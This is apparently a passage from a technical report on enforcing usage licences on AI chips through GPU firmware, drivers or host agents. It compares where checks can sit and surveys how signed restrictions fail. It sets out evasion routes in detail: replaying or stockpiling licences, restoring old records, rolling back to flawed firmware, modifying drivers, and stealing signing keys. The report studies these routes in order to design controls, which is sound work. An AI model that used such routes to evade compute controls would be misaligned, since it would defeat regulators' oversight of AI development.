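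Gu and colleagues examined the traffic between the driver and the GSP in confidential-computing mode and found that NVIDIA encrypts the content of each command but leaves most of the queue-management information readable. An attacker could change this information to make the GSP skip or repeat commands, or receive them out of order. A regulator's approvals should therefore include a sequence number or a nonce inside the signed part.

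Rules that depend on dates are harder to enforce in firmware. Petrie and Aarne want a reliable real-time clock for any such rule, and O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components that on-chip mechanisms may need. Without a battery, an ordinary clock stops when the operator switches the server off. NVIDIA's H100 brief doesn't mention a reliable real-time clock.

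Counting the GPU's clock cycles is only a partial substitute, because the clock speed varies. The H100 NVL runs at between 1,080 and 1,785 million cycles a second in normal use. An allowance of $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ cycles lasts 30 days at the higher speed but 49 days at the lower one. A cycle count can enforce a licence that limits the amount of use, since the operator gets the same number of cycles at either speed, but it can't enforce a calendar deadline.

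The firmware could instead get the time from a trusted server. It would send a nonce through the host and accept only a signed reply that contains the time and that nonce. The operator could delay the reply to make the GPU's clock run behind, so the firmware would count cycles while it waits and reject any reply that takes more than about ten seconds. Even if the operator slowed the GPU to stretch those ten seconds into a few minutes, the error would hardly matter for a 30-day rule. If no reply arrives, the firmware has no trusted date and has to refuse to work.

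Petrie points out that outsiders can usually write to ordinary flash memory, so an operator could restore an old record of past approvals, much like restoring a saved virtual machine. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Fuses would prevent this, but they run out. If each monthly approval used one of 64 spare fuses, the GPU would have none left after five years and four months. Requiring a new approval at every start needs no permanent record, but a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 approvals to resume work after a power cut.

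In all these cases, the firmware can stop the GPU from working, but it can't ensure that a report reaches the regulator. It can only make reporting a condition of further use. For example, the firmware could produce a signed report with a nonce on day 25 and require a signed receipt from the regulator by day 30. If the operator blocks the report, no receipt arrives and the GPU stops working.

This gives an operator who wants to use the GPU a strong reason to deliver the report. But it doesn't help locate a GPU that is in a crate, on a ship or in a server without power. A smuggler who never contacts the regulator can keep the GPU's location secret and still get up to 30 days of use from it.

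A shorter deadline would reduce that to, say, three days, but then a network failure over a long weekend would also stop an honest operator's GPUs.

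## How signed restrictions have failed

A maker's signature shows that a file is genuine, but not that the maker released the right file or that its code works. In 2021 NVIDIA signed the wrong driver and undid its own limit on cryptocurrency mining less than three weeks after GPUs with the limit went on sale.

### NVIDIA's mining limit

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards NVIDIA had designed for gamers. Mining means computing huge numbers of hashes (short digital fingerprints of data), which GPUs do well. NVIDIA responded by limiting Ethereum mining on the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on February 25. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's drivers would detect specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50%.

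AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would have to hack only one driver to remove the Ethereum mining limit from every RTX 3060. In a statement in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, NVIDIA said the limit didn't depend on the driver alone and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's boot firmware prevented users from removing it.

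NVIDIA soon released a driver that passed the handshake, so miners didn't have to break it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that driver 470.05, a version for developers and testers of early Windows releases, lacked part of the code for the limit. NVIDIA said it had inadvertently included code for internal development and withdrew the driver, but many people already had copies. The driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date, so the cards would accept it indefinitely.

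The damage could have been worse, but the driver was for Windows and large mining companies preferred Linux. Some of the driver's other checks also still worked, including one for the narrow connection to the host typical of mining machines.

NVIDIA repaired the limit only for new cards, so owners of earlier cards could keep using the faulty March driver, 470.05. As Smith reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), cards shipped from mid-May needed driver 466.27 or newer. Driver 470.05 was older than 466.27 despite its higher number, so a GPU that only compared release numbers would have accepted it. Smith guessed that NVIDIA had burned fuses in the new chips so that they rejected old boot firmware, and that the new boot firmware required a new driver, which imposed the limit.

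Later in May, NVIDIA also began shipping the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti with the limit. Wuebbling told customers in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it again applied only to newly made cards.

Miners then recovered the lost speed without NVIDIA's help. NiceHash, a mining-software company, reached 70% of full speed in August 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reports that the company announced a full recovery in early May 2022 for every limited model except two. An outside team confirmed the result. Within weeks NiceHash had reached 90% on the remaining two, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

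NiceHash's program is an ordinary application on the host. The version for the last two models required a recent NVIDIA driver, so it didn't rely on the March 2021 driver. None of these reports mentions a forged signature or an altered chip. The limit therefore probably failed in the host's software, either because the driver no longer detected the mining or because the program interfered with the driver's response.

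NVIDIA itself reportedly ended the hashrate limit in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using miners. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that driver 522.25 no longer imposed it, although the release notes didn't mention the change.

NVIDIA has put at least one other restriction entirely in the driver, and that one was simpler to bypass. Its drivers for the RTX 4090, a consumer card, blocked direct data transfers between GPUs, which speed up AI training on several cards. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that allowed these transfers.

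### What carries over to a usage licence

The mining limit had to distinguish Ethereum mining from games, video editing and every other use of a graphics card. A miner who disguised the work well enough could mine at full speed.

Disguising a training run doesn't get around a usage licence, because under the 30-day rule a disguised run uses up the 30 days just as quickly as an undisguised one. Petrie expects a firmware licence to be simpler to build than the mining limit because there is "no need to distinguish between workload types". NiceHash's success is therefore weak evidence against a plain usage licence, but much stronger evidence against a rule that bans training and permits weather simulation.

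NVIDIA could repeat the March mistake with firmware. If it accidentally signed one release without the 30-day rule, an operator could run that release on any GPU that still accepted its version number. In one respect the H100 is in a worse position than the RTX 3060 was, because H100 owners already have years of signed releases without any licence check. Smith pointed out that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limit, so miners had no older version to return to.

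### Four classes of failure

Signed restrictions can fail because of a flaw in the code, a mistaken release, a stolen signing key or a physical attack on the chip:

| Failure | Who can use it | Does one success spread to thousands of GPUs? | Does a firmware update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in signed code | Usually any administrator, once someone has found it | Yes, to all that accept the flawed version | Yes, if the GPU installs it and then rejects the flawed version |
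| Mistaken release by the maker | Any administrator with a copy | Yes, to all that accept the release | Yes, on the same condition |
| Stolen signing key | The thief, and any administrator who gets files signed with the key | Yes, to all that trust the key | Only if it makes the GPU reject the stolen key |
| Physical attack on the chip | An engineer with access to the board, or a state laboratory | Usually not, because each GPU needs separate work | Rarely |

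Flaws in signed code are common. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on September 30, 2026. Of these, 98 were in the GPU driver package, including its kernel layers and firmware, and NVIDIA rated 63 of those as high severity. An operator needs only one working flaw to evade a governance check, though most of these may be useless for that purpose.

An operator can install a flawed version on purpose. Suppose a GPU accepts only firmware version 12 or later, version 13 has a flaw that lets the operator reset the 30-day count, and version 14 fixes it. An operator on version 12 can install 13 and never update to 14. Petrie warns that such a release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. Updates cannot fix a flaw in the GPU's read-only memory.

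NVIDIA could make mistaken releases less harmful by signing development firmware with a separate key that only its own test GPUs trust. A leaked development version would then not load on a customer's GPU. An expiry date would help less, because GPU firmware has no reliable clock of its own.

The 30-day rule depends on two signing keys. Someone with NVIDIA's firmware key could sign firmware that omits the rule, while someone with the regulator's key could issue unlimited approvals without changing the firmware. Petrie adds that an attacker may not need to steal the firmware key if they can persuade an NVIDIA employee to put a back door in a signed release. In 2022, intruders did steal two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing Windows software, though not its keys for GPU firmware.

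A regulator can reduce the risk by dividing its authority. Petrie suggests that a GPU could require signatures from, for example, two thirds of a group of approved regulators. Petrie's later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million GPUs were split into 100 batches, a thief with one key could approve only 10,000 of them. The regulators would also need secure backups, because losing every copy of a key would eventually disable honest operators' GPUs.

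Physical attacks are harder to repeat. Petrie expects them to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to apply reliably to thousands of chips. If a laboratory needed two days for each GPU, 10,000 GPUs would take one team almost 55 years. A physical attack would be easier to repeat if it uncovered a flaw in code that all the GPUs share. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* has already demonstrated a physical attack on the security processor in AMD's server chips.

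A firmware update can sometimes add protection against a physical attack, but it can't make an extracted key secret again. Whoever runs the verifier can set it to reject that GPU's key, but only if they know about the theft.

### AI and the search for firmware flaws

AI models can now find serious flaws in firmware. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described one in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. EDK II code runs on the host and starts the server before the operating system loads. According to 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw without human hints, then wrote a patch, test cases and detection rules.

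Google's AI and Anthropic's AI independently found the same 18-year-old UEFI boot flaw. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) dates Google's discovery to May and Anthropic's to early September. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while secure boot was on. A flaw like this could let an operator run a modified driver on a server that a regulator had locked to approved software.

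Models can also attack software whose source code is not public. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five multi-step attacks on widely used products, including Windows and the Safari browser. Models can help defenders too. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel.

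These cases concern host software, so they are only indirect evidence about GPU firmware. They suggest that makers gain the most before a release. NVIDIA has its firmware's source code and can have a model search it for weeks before signing it, while outsiders mostly have to work from compiled files. Access to source code matters because, according to ThreatRoundup, Anthropic's model found the EDK II flaw from source code alone.

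After a release, AI probably helps operators more than it helps NVIDIA. The EDK II project merged the fix in October, but Anthropic expects it to take months to pass through chip companies, firmware developers and server makers to the machines in use. An ordinary server owner wants that fix as soon as possible, but an operator evading the 30-day rule would refuse it. NVIDIA also can't count on keeping a flaw secret while it prepares an update, since Anthropic warns that several AIs will increasingly find the same flaw independently.

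The operator therefore has the advantage on H100s already in use. NVIDIA may have the advantage on new GPUs if it searches the firmware thoroughly for flaws and sets a high minimum firmware version in the factory.

### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a location check that would identify each GPU by small manufacturing differences instead of by a stored key that a laboratory could extract.

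The test program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. An H200 (a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100) has more than a hundred of these units. In each round, one thread in each unit waits for a short random delay, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the order. Tiny differences between chips affect this order, and the results of many rounds together form the fingerprint.

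To rule out replays, the verifier sends a new seed for each check, a number that determines the threads and the delays. Before selling a GPU, the maker would run the program with many seeds and record the results. The verifier would later compare the GPU's reply with the recorded result for that seed.

Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s from a cloud provider, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and two as later checks. They matched each check to the closest recorded fingerprint, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between entries. This identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. When they ran the program twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

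That is a good result for a small test, but at 98.8% accuracy, checking 10,000 GPUs once each would misidentify about 120. The number would probably be higher, because each fingerprint would have 10,000 possible matches instead of 24. Tee and Happel also want to know whether fingerprints stay stable when a GPU changes temperature, loses power or moves to another site.

To record enough seeds for five years of daily checks, the maker would also have to run every GPU for almost 12 hours before selling it. The checks would need 1,825 seeds, and each seed takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

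The running time is a bigger problem for locating the GPU. If the 2.9 seconds varied by just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the verifier would have to allow for another 2,900 kilometres at fibre speed, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An operator who cut the running time by 10% would gain 290 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach any point on Earth and return. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might optimise the program or raise the GPU's clock speed, and that the method fails if someone can simulate a GPU well enough to compute its fingerprint elsewhere. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who defeats one would still have to defeat the next.

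*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies a similar idea to consumer Blackwell cards, using measurements that an ordinary cloud tenant can make without NVIDIA's keys. A regulator could use such methods even if it didn't trust those keys. A fingerprint identifies a GPU but can't stop it or show which firmware it runs.

### Authorisation circuits throughout the chip

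Stopping a GPU under physical attack requires different hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes building the check into the chip's own circuits, in thousands of places. Each "security block" controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Its usage allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random nonce, which the operator forwards to the regulator. If the regulator returns a signed licence for that nonce, the block raises its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance is zero, the block disables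 its part of the chip, which makes the chip's results useless.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The number of blocks makes a physical attack impractical. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging neighboring circuits. If each took one minute, 5,000 blocks would take about three and a half days. An attack that only raised the allowances would have to start again whenever the chip lost power. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

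The main design also has no secret for a laboratory to extract, because each block contains only the regulator's public key. But that key is built into the circuit, so if somebody stole the matching private key, no update could make the chip reject signatures made with it.

Thousands of identical blocks would also share any design flaw, so an operator who found a way to raise one block's allowance through software could probably do the same to all of them. Petrie therefore recommends several independent designs on each chip, including one that doesn't use cryptography. In that design, the block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 that the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all $2^{25}$ possibilities, about 34 million, would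 take roughly a year at one attempt a second. This block would still work if someone broke the signature scheme, but a laboratory might be able to read its secret bits.

Petrie's design is still a proposal, and it can protect only future chips. A flaw in the blocks could also stop honest operators' chips, and NVIDIA couldn't fix the flaw with a firmware update.

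## One usage licence tried in all three places

In 2024, before proposing off-switch circuits throughout the chip, Petrie designed a simpler usage licence that NVIDIA could add to existing GPUs with a firmware update. This is a form of offline licensing, so the GPU needs no network connection. The GPU reads a signed file, which the operator could bring on a memory stick, and works until it has used up the amount of use the file allows.

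The design is a proposal, and Petrie calls it a best guess at how to implement offline licensing quickly. But it is detailed enough to assess how well the same licence would work in an agent, in the kernel driver and in firmware.

### What the GPU does with a licence

Each licence contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the GPU it is for, and a licence number. The regulator signs all three together. Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles.

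Say a GPU has used licences 1 to 7 and the operator supplies number 8. After secure boot, the GPU goes through these steps:

1. It looks for an unused licence in its local storage. Ideally it stores several, so that it can move on to the next one without interrupting a job.
2. It verifies the regulator's signature, using a public key inside the firmware file. NVIDIA's own signature on that file stops the operator from substituting another key.
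3. It confirms that the licence contains its own ID, that 8 is higher than any number it has used, and that the amount is reasonable (not negative, for example). The operator can't alter the amount, so this last test mainly catches mistakes by the regulator.
4. It permanently records that it has used number 8, then adds $10^{15}$ cycles to its allowance.
5. It subtracts cycles from the allowance as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 1. If it finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.

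The GPU has to record the licence number when it starts using the licence. If it recorded the number only when the allowance ran out, the operator could switch the GPU off just before then and reuse the licence.

An unlicensed GPU could also be slowed instead of halted. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which a GPU without a licence drops to 1% of its performance. Ten thousand such GPUs would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

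### What people have built so far

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated Petrie's design on an AI chip, although Petrie thought in 2024 that existing chips might support it within a year. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The lack of prototypes is weak evidence of how hard the engineering is, because only NVIDIA can sign firmware for an H100, so outsiders can't build one without its help.

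CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), one of two reports that Petrie builds on, gave a less optimistic timeline. It suggested firmware licences as an early measure for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, with stronger hardware to follow. It estimated that such mechanisms would take months at best, and more likely years, to develop and deploy.

Several projects have built something similar to one part of the design. *GuardAIn* describes a prototype that modifies the firmware of an AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A, to verify the planned computation before it starts, so that a malicious host can't insert a command to copy out the customer's data. This is good evidence that an AI chip's firmware can check work before running it, but the prototype protects confidentiality and doesn't issue or count licences.

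Another prototype has an off-switch for an AI model instead of a chip. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a system that lets a model's owner lend it out inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor. The owner can track how much the borrower uses the model and block further use immediately. In Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance*, the developers caution that the system may not be ready to deploy, because it runs on Intel's ordinary processors and still lacks defences against some hardware attacks. The system also can't stop a borrower from training a different model on the same hardware.

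Intel On Demand was the closest commercial example, since the processor itself verified the licences. But the Tom's Hardware article *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and has apparently abandoned the programme. Customers had complained about paying extra for features already inside processors they owned. A GPU licence could well meet similar resistance, even if the regulator charged nothing.

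### How long a licence lasts

At an assumed clock speed of 1.75 GHz, or 1.75 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example licence lasts

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.75 \times 10^{9}} \approx 571{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.6 \text{ days}.$$

This speed is close to the maximum of 1,755 MHz that NVIDIA lists for the plug-in version of the H100. At the card's base speed of 1,125 MHz, the same licence would last 10.3 days.

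Clock cycles measure how long the GPU is switched on, not how much work it does. A GPU waiting for data uses up its licence as quickly as one training a model at the same clock speed. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations a second can do about $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ on one licence, while an idle GPU does none.

Petrie accepts this because the design is meant only to turn GPUs on or off, and because running time is simple to regulate. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and probably most have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. If the readings disagreed, the GPU would have to penalise the operator, for example by discarding the GPU's remaining allowance.

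### Running out of fuses

The GPU needs a record of which licences it has used, and that record must survive a loss of power. Petrie suggests storing it in spare fuses. Each licence has to burn at least one fuse, however the firmware encodes the licence numbers, so a GPU with 100 spare fuses can accept at most 100 licences in its lifetime.

If those 100 licences have to last for five years, or 1,826 days, each must cover about 18 days. That is $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ cycles at 1.75 GHz, almost three times the amount in the example licence. The length of a licence depends heavily on the number of spare fuses, which Petrie can only guess is in the tens or hundreds:

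| Spare fuses | Time each licence must cover | Cycles per licence at 1.75 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 100 | 18 days | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 276 | 6.6 days | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |

The last row is roughly what *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would provide for daily licences in a fuse-based variant. Shorter licences are better for the regulator because a stolen GPU keeps working until its current licence runs out. With only 10 spare fuses, a thief who took a GPU just after its licence was renewed could use it for six months.

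These figures assume that the GPU never restarts. In Petrie's design, the GPU loses its unused allowance when it loses power, so it needs a new licence at every start. A hundred restarts would use up all 100 fuses. If the GPU restarted every ten minutes, it would work for less than 17 hours in total. If it restarted every two weeks, it would run out of fuses in less than four years. The GPU could then never accept another licence, even if a regulator wanted to grant one.

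This also discourages operators from switching off idle GPUs. If an operator has five days of allowance left and no work for the weekend, leaving the GPU on at full clock speed would use two of those days, but switching it off would lose all five.

NVIDIA's licences for virtual GPUs have a milder version of this problem. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that if a virtual machine shuts down abruptly, its licence can stay reserved for seven days, so a test lab that constantly creates and destroys virtual machines can run out of licences. NVIDIA's solution is to lend licences for shorter periods. This wouldn't work for a GPU that records licences in fuses, because burning a fuse is permanent.

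Losing the allowance at power-off is at least safe for the regulator. By contrast, NVIDIA lets an unlicensed virtual GPU run at full capability for the first 20 minutes after the virtual machine starts. A customer could apparently avoid the first slowdown by restarting the virtual machine every 19 minutes, though that would be too disruptive for most work.

New hardware could preserve the unused allowance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a small capacitor that stores enough energy to save the count when the power fails. Without one, the GPU could save its count every hour and deduct an extra hour at each start, to cover any use since the last save. A hundred restarts would then use up about four days of allowance instead of 100 licences. But the memory that holds the count would have to be out of the operator's reach, and the existing GPUs that Petrie's firmware-only design would run on may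 not have enough memory of this kind.

### Asking the regulator at every start

Petrie also describes a version that needs no record of used licences. When the GPU starts, it generates a request containing a nonce. The operator forwards the request to the regulator, who signs it and sends it back. The GPU verifies the signature and runs a set number of operations before it has to generate another request.

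The nonce makes the reply useless after the next restart, so the GPU burns no fuses and can restart as often as necessary. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses the same method in its main design, with 128-bit nonces, which make the chance of a repeat negligible even after trillions of licences.

The disadvantage is that every restart now depends on the regulator. A GPU with three ordinary licences in storage can restart during a network failure, but one that needs a fresh reply has to wait. Petrie suggests the regulator could sign requests from pre-approved GPUs immediately, which would keep the wait short as long as the regulator's servers and the operator's network were working.

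Data centres with no internet connection would have more trouble. Staff could bring in several months' supply of ordinary licences at once, but fresh authorisation would require them to carry the GPUs' requests out and the replies back in after every power cut. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes using satellite links or physically transporting storage devices in emergencies, and making licences last long enough for people to restore communication.

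An operator could also attack the GPU's random-number generator. If the operator could make it produce the same nonce twice, for instance by disturbing the GPU's power supply, the GPU would accept an old reply. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes combining several sources of randomness to make this harder.

For existing GPUs, fresh authorisation still seems better than fuses. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows how many fuses are free, and an operator can recover from a delayed reply but not from running out of fuses. An H100 presumably already has a good random-number generator, since its confidential-computing mode needs one to create encryption keys.

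### The same licence in an agent, the driver and firmware

NVIDIA could also write this licence check as an agent or as part of the kernel driver. The most important parts of the check are the counter that tracks the remaining allowance, the record of used licences, and the code that halts the GPU.

| | Agent | Kernel driver | GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | The agent's memory on the host | The driver's memory on the host | Protected memory on the GPU |
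| Record of used licences | A file on the host's disk | A file on the host's disk | Fuses in the GPU |
| Halt | The agent ends programs that use the GPU | The driver closes contexts and refuses new ones | The firmware stops the GPU from accepting work |
| Parts an administrator can change | All three | All three | None, if the GPU blocks the host's access to them |

An agent could estimate the number of cycles by reading the clock speed from NVIDIA's management library once a minute. At 1,755 MHz, the GPU completes about $1.05 \times 10^{11}$ cycles a minute, so the licence would run out after about 9,500 readings. The agent would then end every program on the GPU.

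An administrator could change the agent's counter, delete its record of used licences, or install a library that reports a clock speed of zero. Deleting the agent is easier still. Because the licence works offline, the regulator doesn't expect regular reports and wouldn't notice the agent was gone.

The driver is in a better position to count usage because it manages the GPU directly and the operator can't simply delete it. But an operator who can build NVIDIA's driver from source can first remove the licence check. If the driver keeps its record of used licences in a file, the operator can also leave the driver unmodified, restore an old copy of the file every 6.6 days and load the same licence again.

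The driver also needs a reliable source for its count. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the performance counters in today's AI chips. If the driver relied on one of these counters, a program could keep the allowance from running out by resetting the counter every hour.

In firmware, the GSP could count down the allowance and stop the GPU at zero. NVIDIA would still have to prevent the host from resetting the counter or writing to the memory that contains the allowance. O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter that resets only under defined conditions, such as when the GPU accepts a new licence.

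An administrator could still avoid the firmware check by installing an older signed release, unless rollback protection prevents it. The licence files can stay on the host, because the operator gains nothing by deleting or editing them.

### Moving only the halt into firmware

NVIDIA might prefer to add as little new code as possible to the GPU's firmware, perhaps only the code that stops the GPU. The driver would count cycles and send a "stop" message when the allowance reached zero. The operator could not remove the firmware code, but could delete the line in the driver that sends the message, and the GPU would then run indefinitely.

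Reversing the default wouldn't help. The firmware could stop the GPU unless the driver confirmed every minute that some allowance remained, but a modified driver would keep sending that confirmation for five years. Signing the message wouldn't help either, because an administrator could copy the driver's key.

The firmware could also verify the licence itself and leave only the counting to the driver. It would correctly confirm that the regulator had approved $10^{15}$ cycles for this GPU, but it would rely on the driver for the number of cycles used. If the driver were modified to always report zero, a licence meant for 6.6 days would never run out.

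Any of the three parts can defeat the check if it stays on the host:

| Part that stays on the host | What the operator changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | The driver always reports zero cycles used | One licence lasts forever |
| Record of used licences | The driver reports that every licence is new | The operator loads the same licence about 276 times in five years |
| Halt | The driver ignores the firmware's "stop" message | The GPU keeps working with no allowance |

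Fresh authorisation at every start makes the second row unnecessary, since the GPU no longer needs the record. The firmware would still have to generate the nonce. If the driver supplied it, the operator could use the same number every time and replay the regulator's first reply.

### Reuse, copying and stockpiling

With all three parts in firmware, an operator may still try to get more use out of genuine licences.

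The simplest attempt to cheat is to use one licence twice on the same GPU. The GPU rejects licence number 8 the second time because 8 is no longer higher than the highest number it has used. It therefore needs to store only that number, not a full list of used licences. This slightly inconveniences honest operators, because someone who accidentally loads number 9 before number 8 can no longer use number 8.

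Preventing an operator from copying a licence to other GPUs requires a different defence. Each GPU records only the licences it has used, so a second GPU would accept licence number 8 as new. The GPU's ID in the licence prevents this only if the operator can't change the ID stored in the GPU. Otherwise the operator could give 10,000 GPUs the same ID and run them all with one licence every 6.6 days.

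If a chip has no permanent ID, Petrie suggests generating one at random and storing it in secure memory. The operator must read the ID to request a licence, so it doesn't need to be secret. This defence would be much weaker in an agent, because the agent gets the GPU's ID through software on the host. A modified library could return whatever ID the licence contained.

Stockpiling means saving genuine licences for later. If the regulator issues a licence for each GPU every 6.6 days, an operator who collects them for six months while a GPU is switched off ends up with 27 spares. The GPU could then run for almost six months after the regulator stopped issuing licences. This matters most in an emergency, such as when a regulator wants to pause AI chip use after someone discovers a dangerous capability.

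Petrie's solution is to make operators prove they have used old licences before they get new ones. The GPU would include the highest licence number it has used in a signed attestation report, and the regulator would issue licence 10 only after the GPU had used licence 8. The operator couldn't load all the spares at once to make them look used, because the GPU accepts a new licence only when it starts or when its allowance reaches zero. Restarting the GPU to load the next licence would throw away the previous allowance.

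An expiry date would be another solution. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a secure real-time clock so the GPU could reject expired licences. A firmware update can't add such a clock to existing GPUs. Fresh authorisation avoids the problem more easily, because an operator can't collect replies in advance for nonces the GPU hasn't generated yet.

With ordinary licences, the regulator has to decide how many spares to allow. Honest operators need at least one to get through a network failure. If each licence lasts 18 days and the operator has just started one with a spare stored, the GPU can run for about 37 days after the regulator stops issuing licences.

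## What each placement can see

A licence that counts clock cycles needs no information about what the GPU is doing, but a rule that covers only training, or only models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, needs much more. GPU firmware is the hardest of the three placements to bypass, but it is a poor place to find out who is using the GPU or how many other GPUs are working on the same job.

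### How work reaches the GPU

Programs normally send work to an NVIDIA GPU without involving the kernel driver or the GSP, the GPU's management processor. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced the route:

1. When a program starts to use the GPU, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries ask the kernel driver for a queue and for direct access to the "doorbell", a register on the GPU.
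2. To launch a calculation, the libraries write its commands into a buffer in memory.
3. They add an eight-byte entry to the queue with the address and length of those commands.
4. They write the queue's number to the doorbell.
5. A hardware unit in the GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to the units that do the arithmetic or copy the data.

The kernel driver takes part only in the first step. The other four repeat for every new batch of work. NVIDIA built the route this way because switching from a program into the operating system's kernel and back takes time.

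The GSP isn't on this route either. Gu and colleagues found that it communicates only with the kernel driver, so it receives no message when a program rings the doorbell.

A modified driver can still observe every launch. Yan and colleagues wrote one that gives the program an ordinary page of memory in place of the real doorbell. It also sets a watchpoint on that page, which makes the processor interrupt the program when it writes to a chosen address. Each launch then pauses while the driver copies the commands and rings the real doorbell. Yan and colleagues wanted to study performance, but a governance check could use the same method. The check would slow every launch, and the operator could delete it like any other driver code.

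Launch counts would be a poor measure of work because CUDA can submit a prepared series of operations together. Yan and colleagues found that newer CUDA releases do this with fewer commands than older ones.

The driver has a better view of queues and memory. *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added about 100 lines to NVIDIA's open driver so that administrators could attach small programs to it. These programs run whenever the driver creates or removes a queue, and they can block a new one. They also run at page faults, which happen when a calculation needs data that isn't in the GPU's memory. Training a neural network produced faults in regular blocks, while searching a large index produced scattered ones, so the pattern gives some hint of what the GPU is doing. But a job whose data fits in the GPU's memory causes few faults, if any.

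Software on the host cannot observe what happens inside a calculation, because the GPU's own hardware controls which threads run where and when. To observe this, Zheng and colleagues had to insert extra code into each GPU program before it ran.

In confidential-computing mode, programs can send signed commands through a security processor called SEC2, which verifies them before the GPU runs them, according to Gu and colleagues. SEC2 may be a good place for a check, although verification only requires it to establish that nobody altered the commands, not to determine what they compute. NVIDIA also notes that this mode already increases launch overhead, so customers would probably notice if a check added more.

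### The signals in each layer

The table below compares what a check could observe in each placement when confidential-computing mode is off. "Direct" means the check can read the value, and "inferred" means it has to estimate the value from something else.

"Signed" means that NVIDIA could write firmware that signs the reading with the GPU's own key. The attestation reports that Gu and colleagues examined cover firmware and configuration but not how the GPU is used, so NVIDIA's GPUs don't appear to do this today.

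| Signal | Agent | Kernel driver | GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and clocks | Direct, unsigned | Direct, unsigned | Direct, signed |
| Utilisation | Direct, unsigned | Direct, unsigned | Direct, signed |
| Memory allocation | Direct, unsigned | Direct, unsigned | Inferred, signed |
| Process and user identity | Direct, unsigned | Direct, unsigned | Unavailable |
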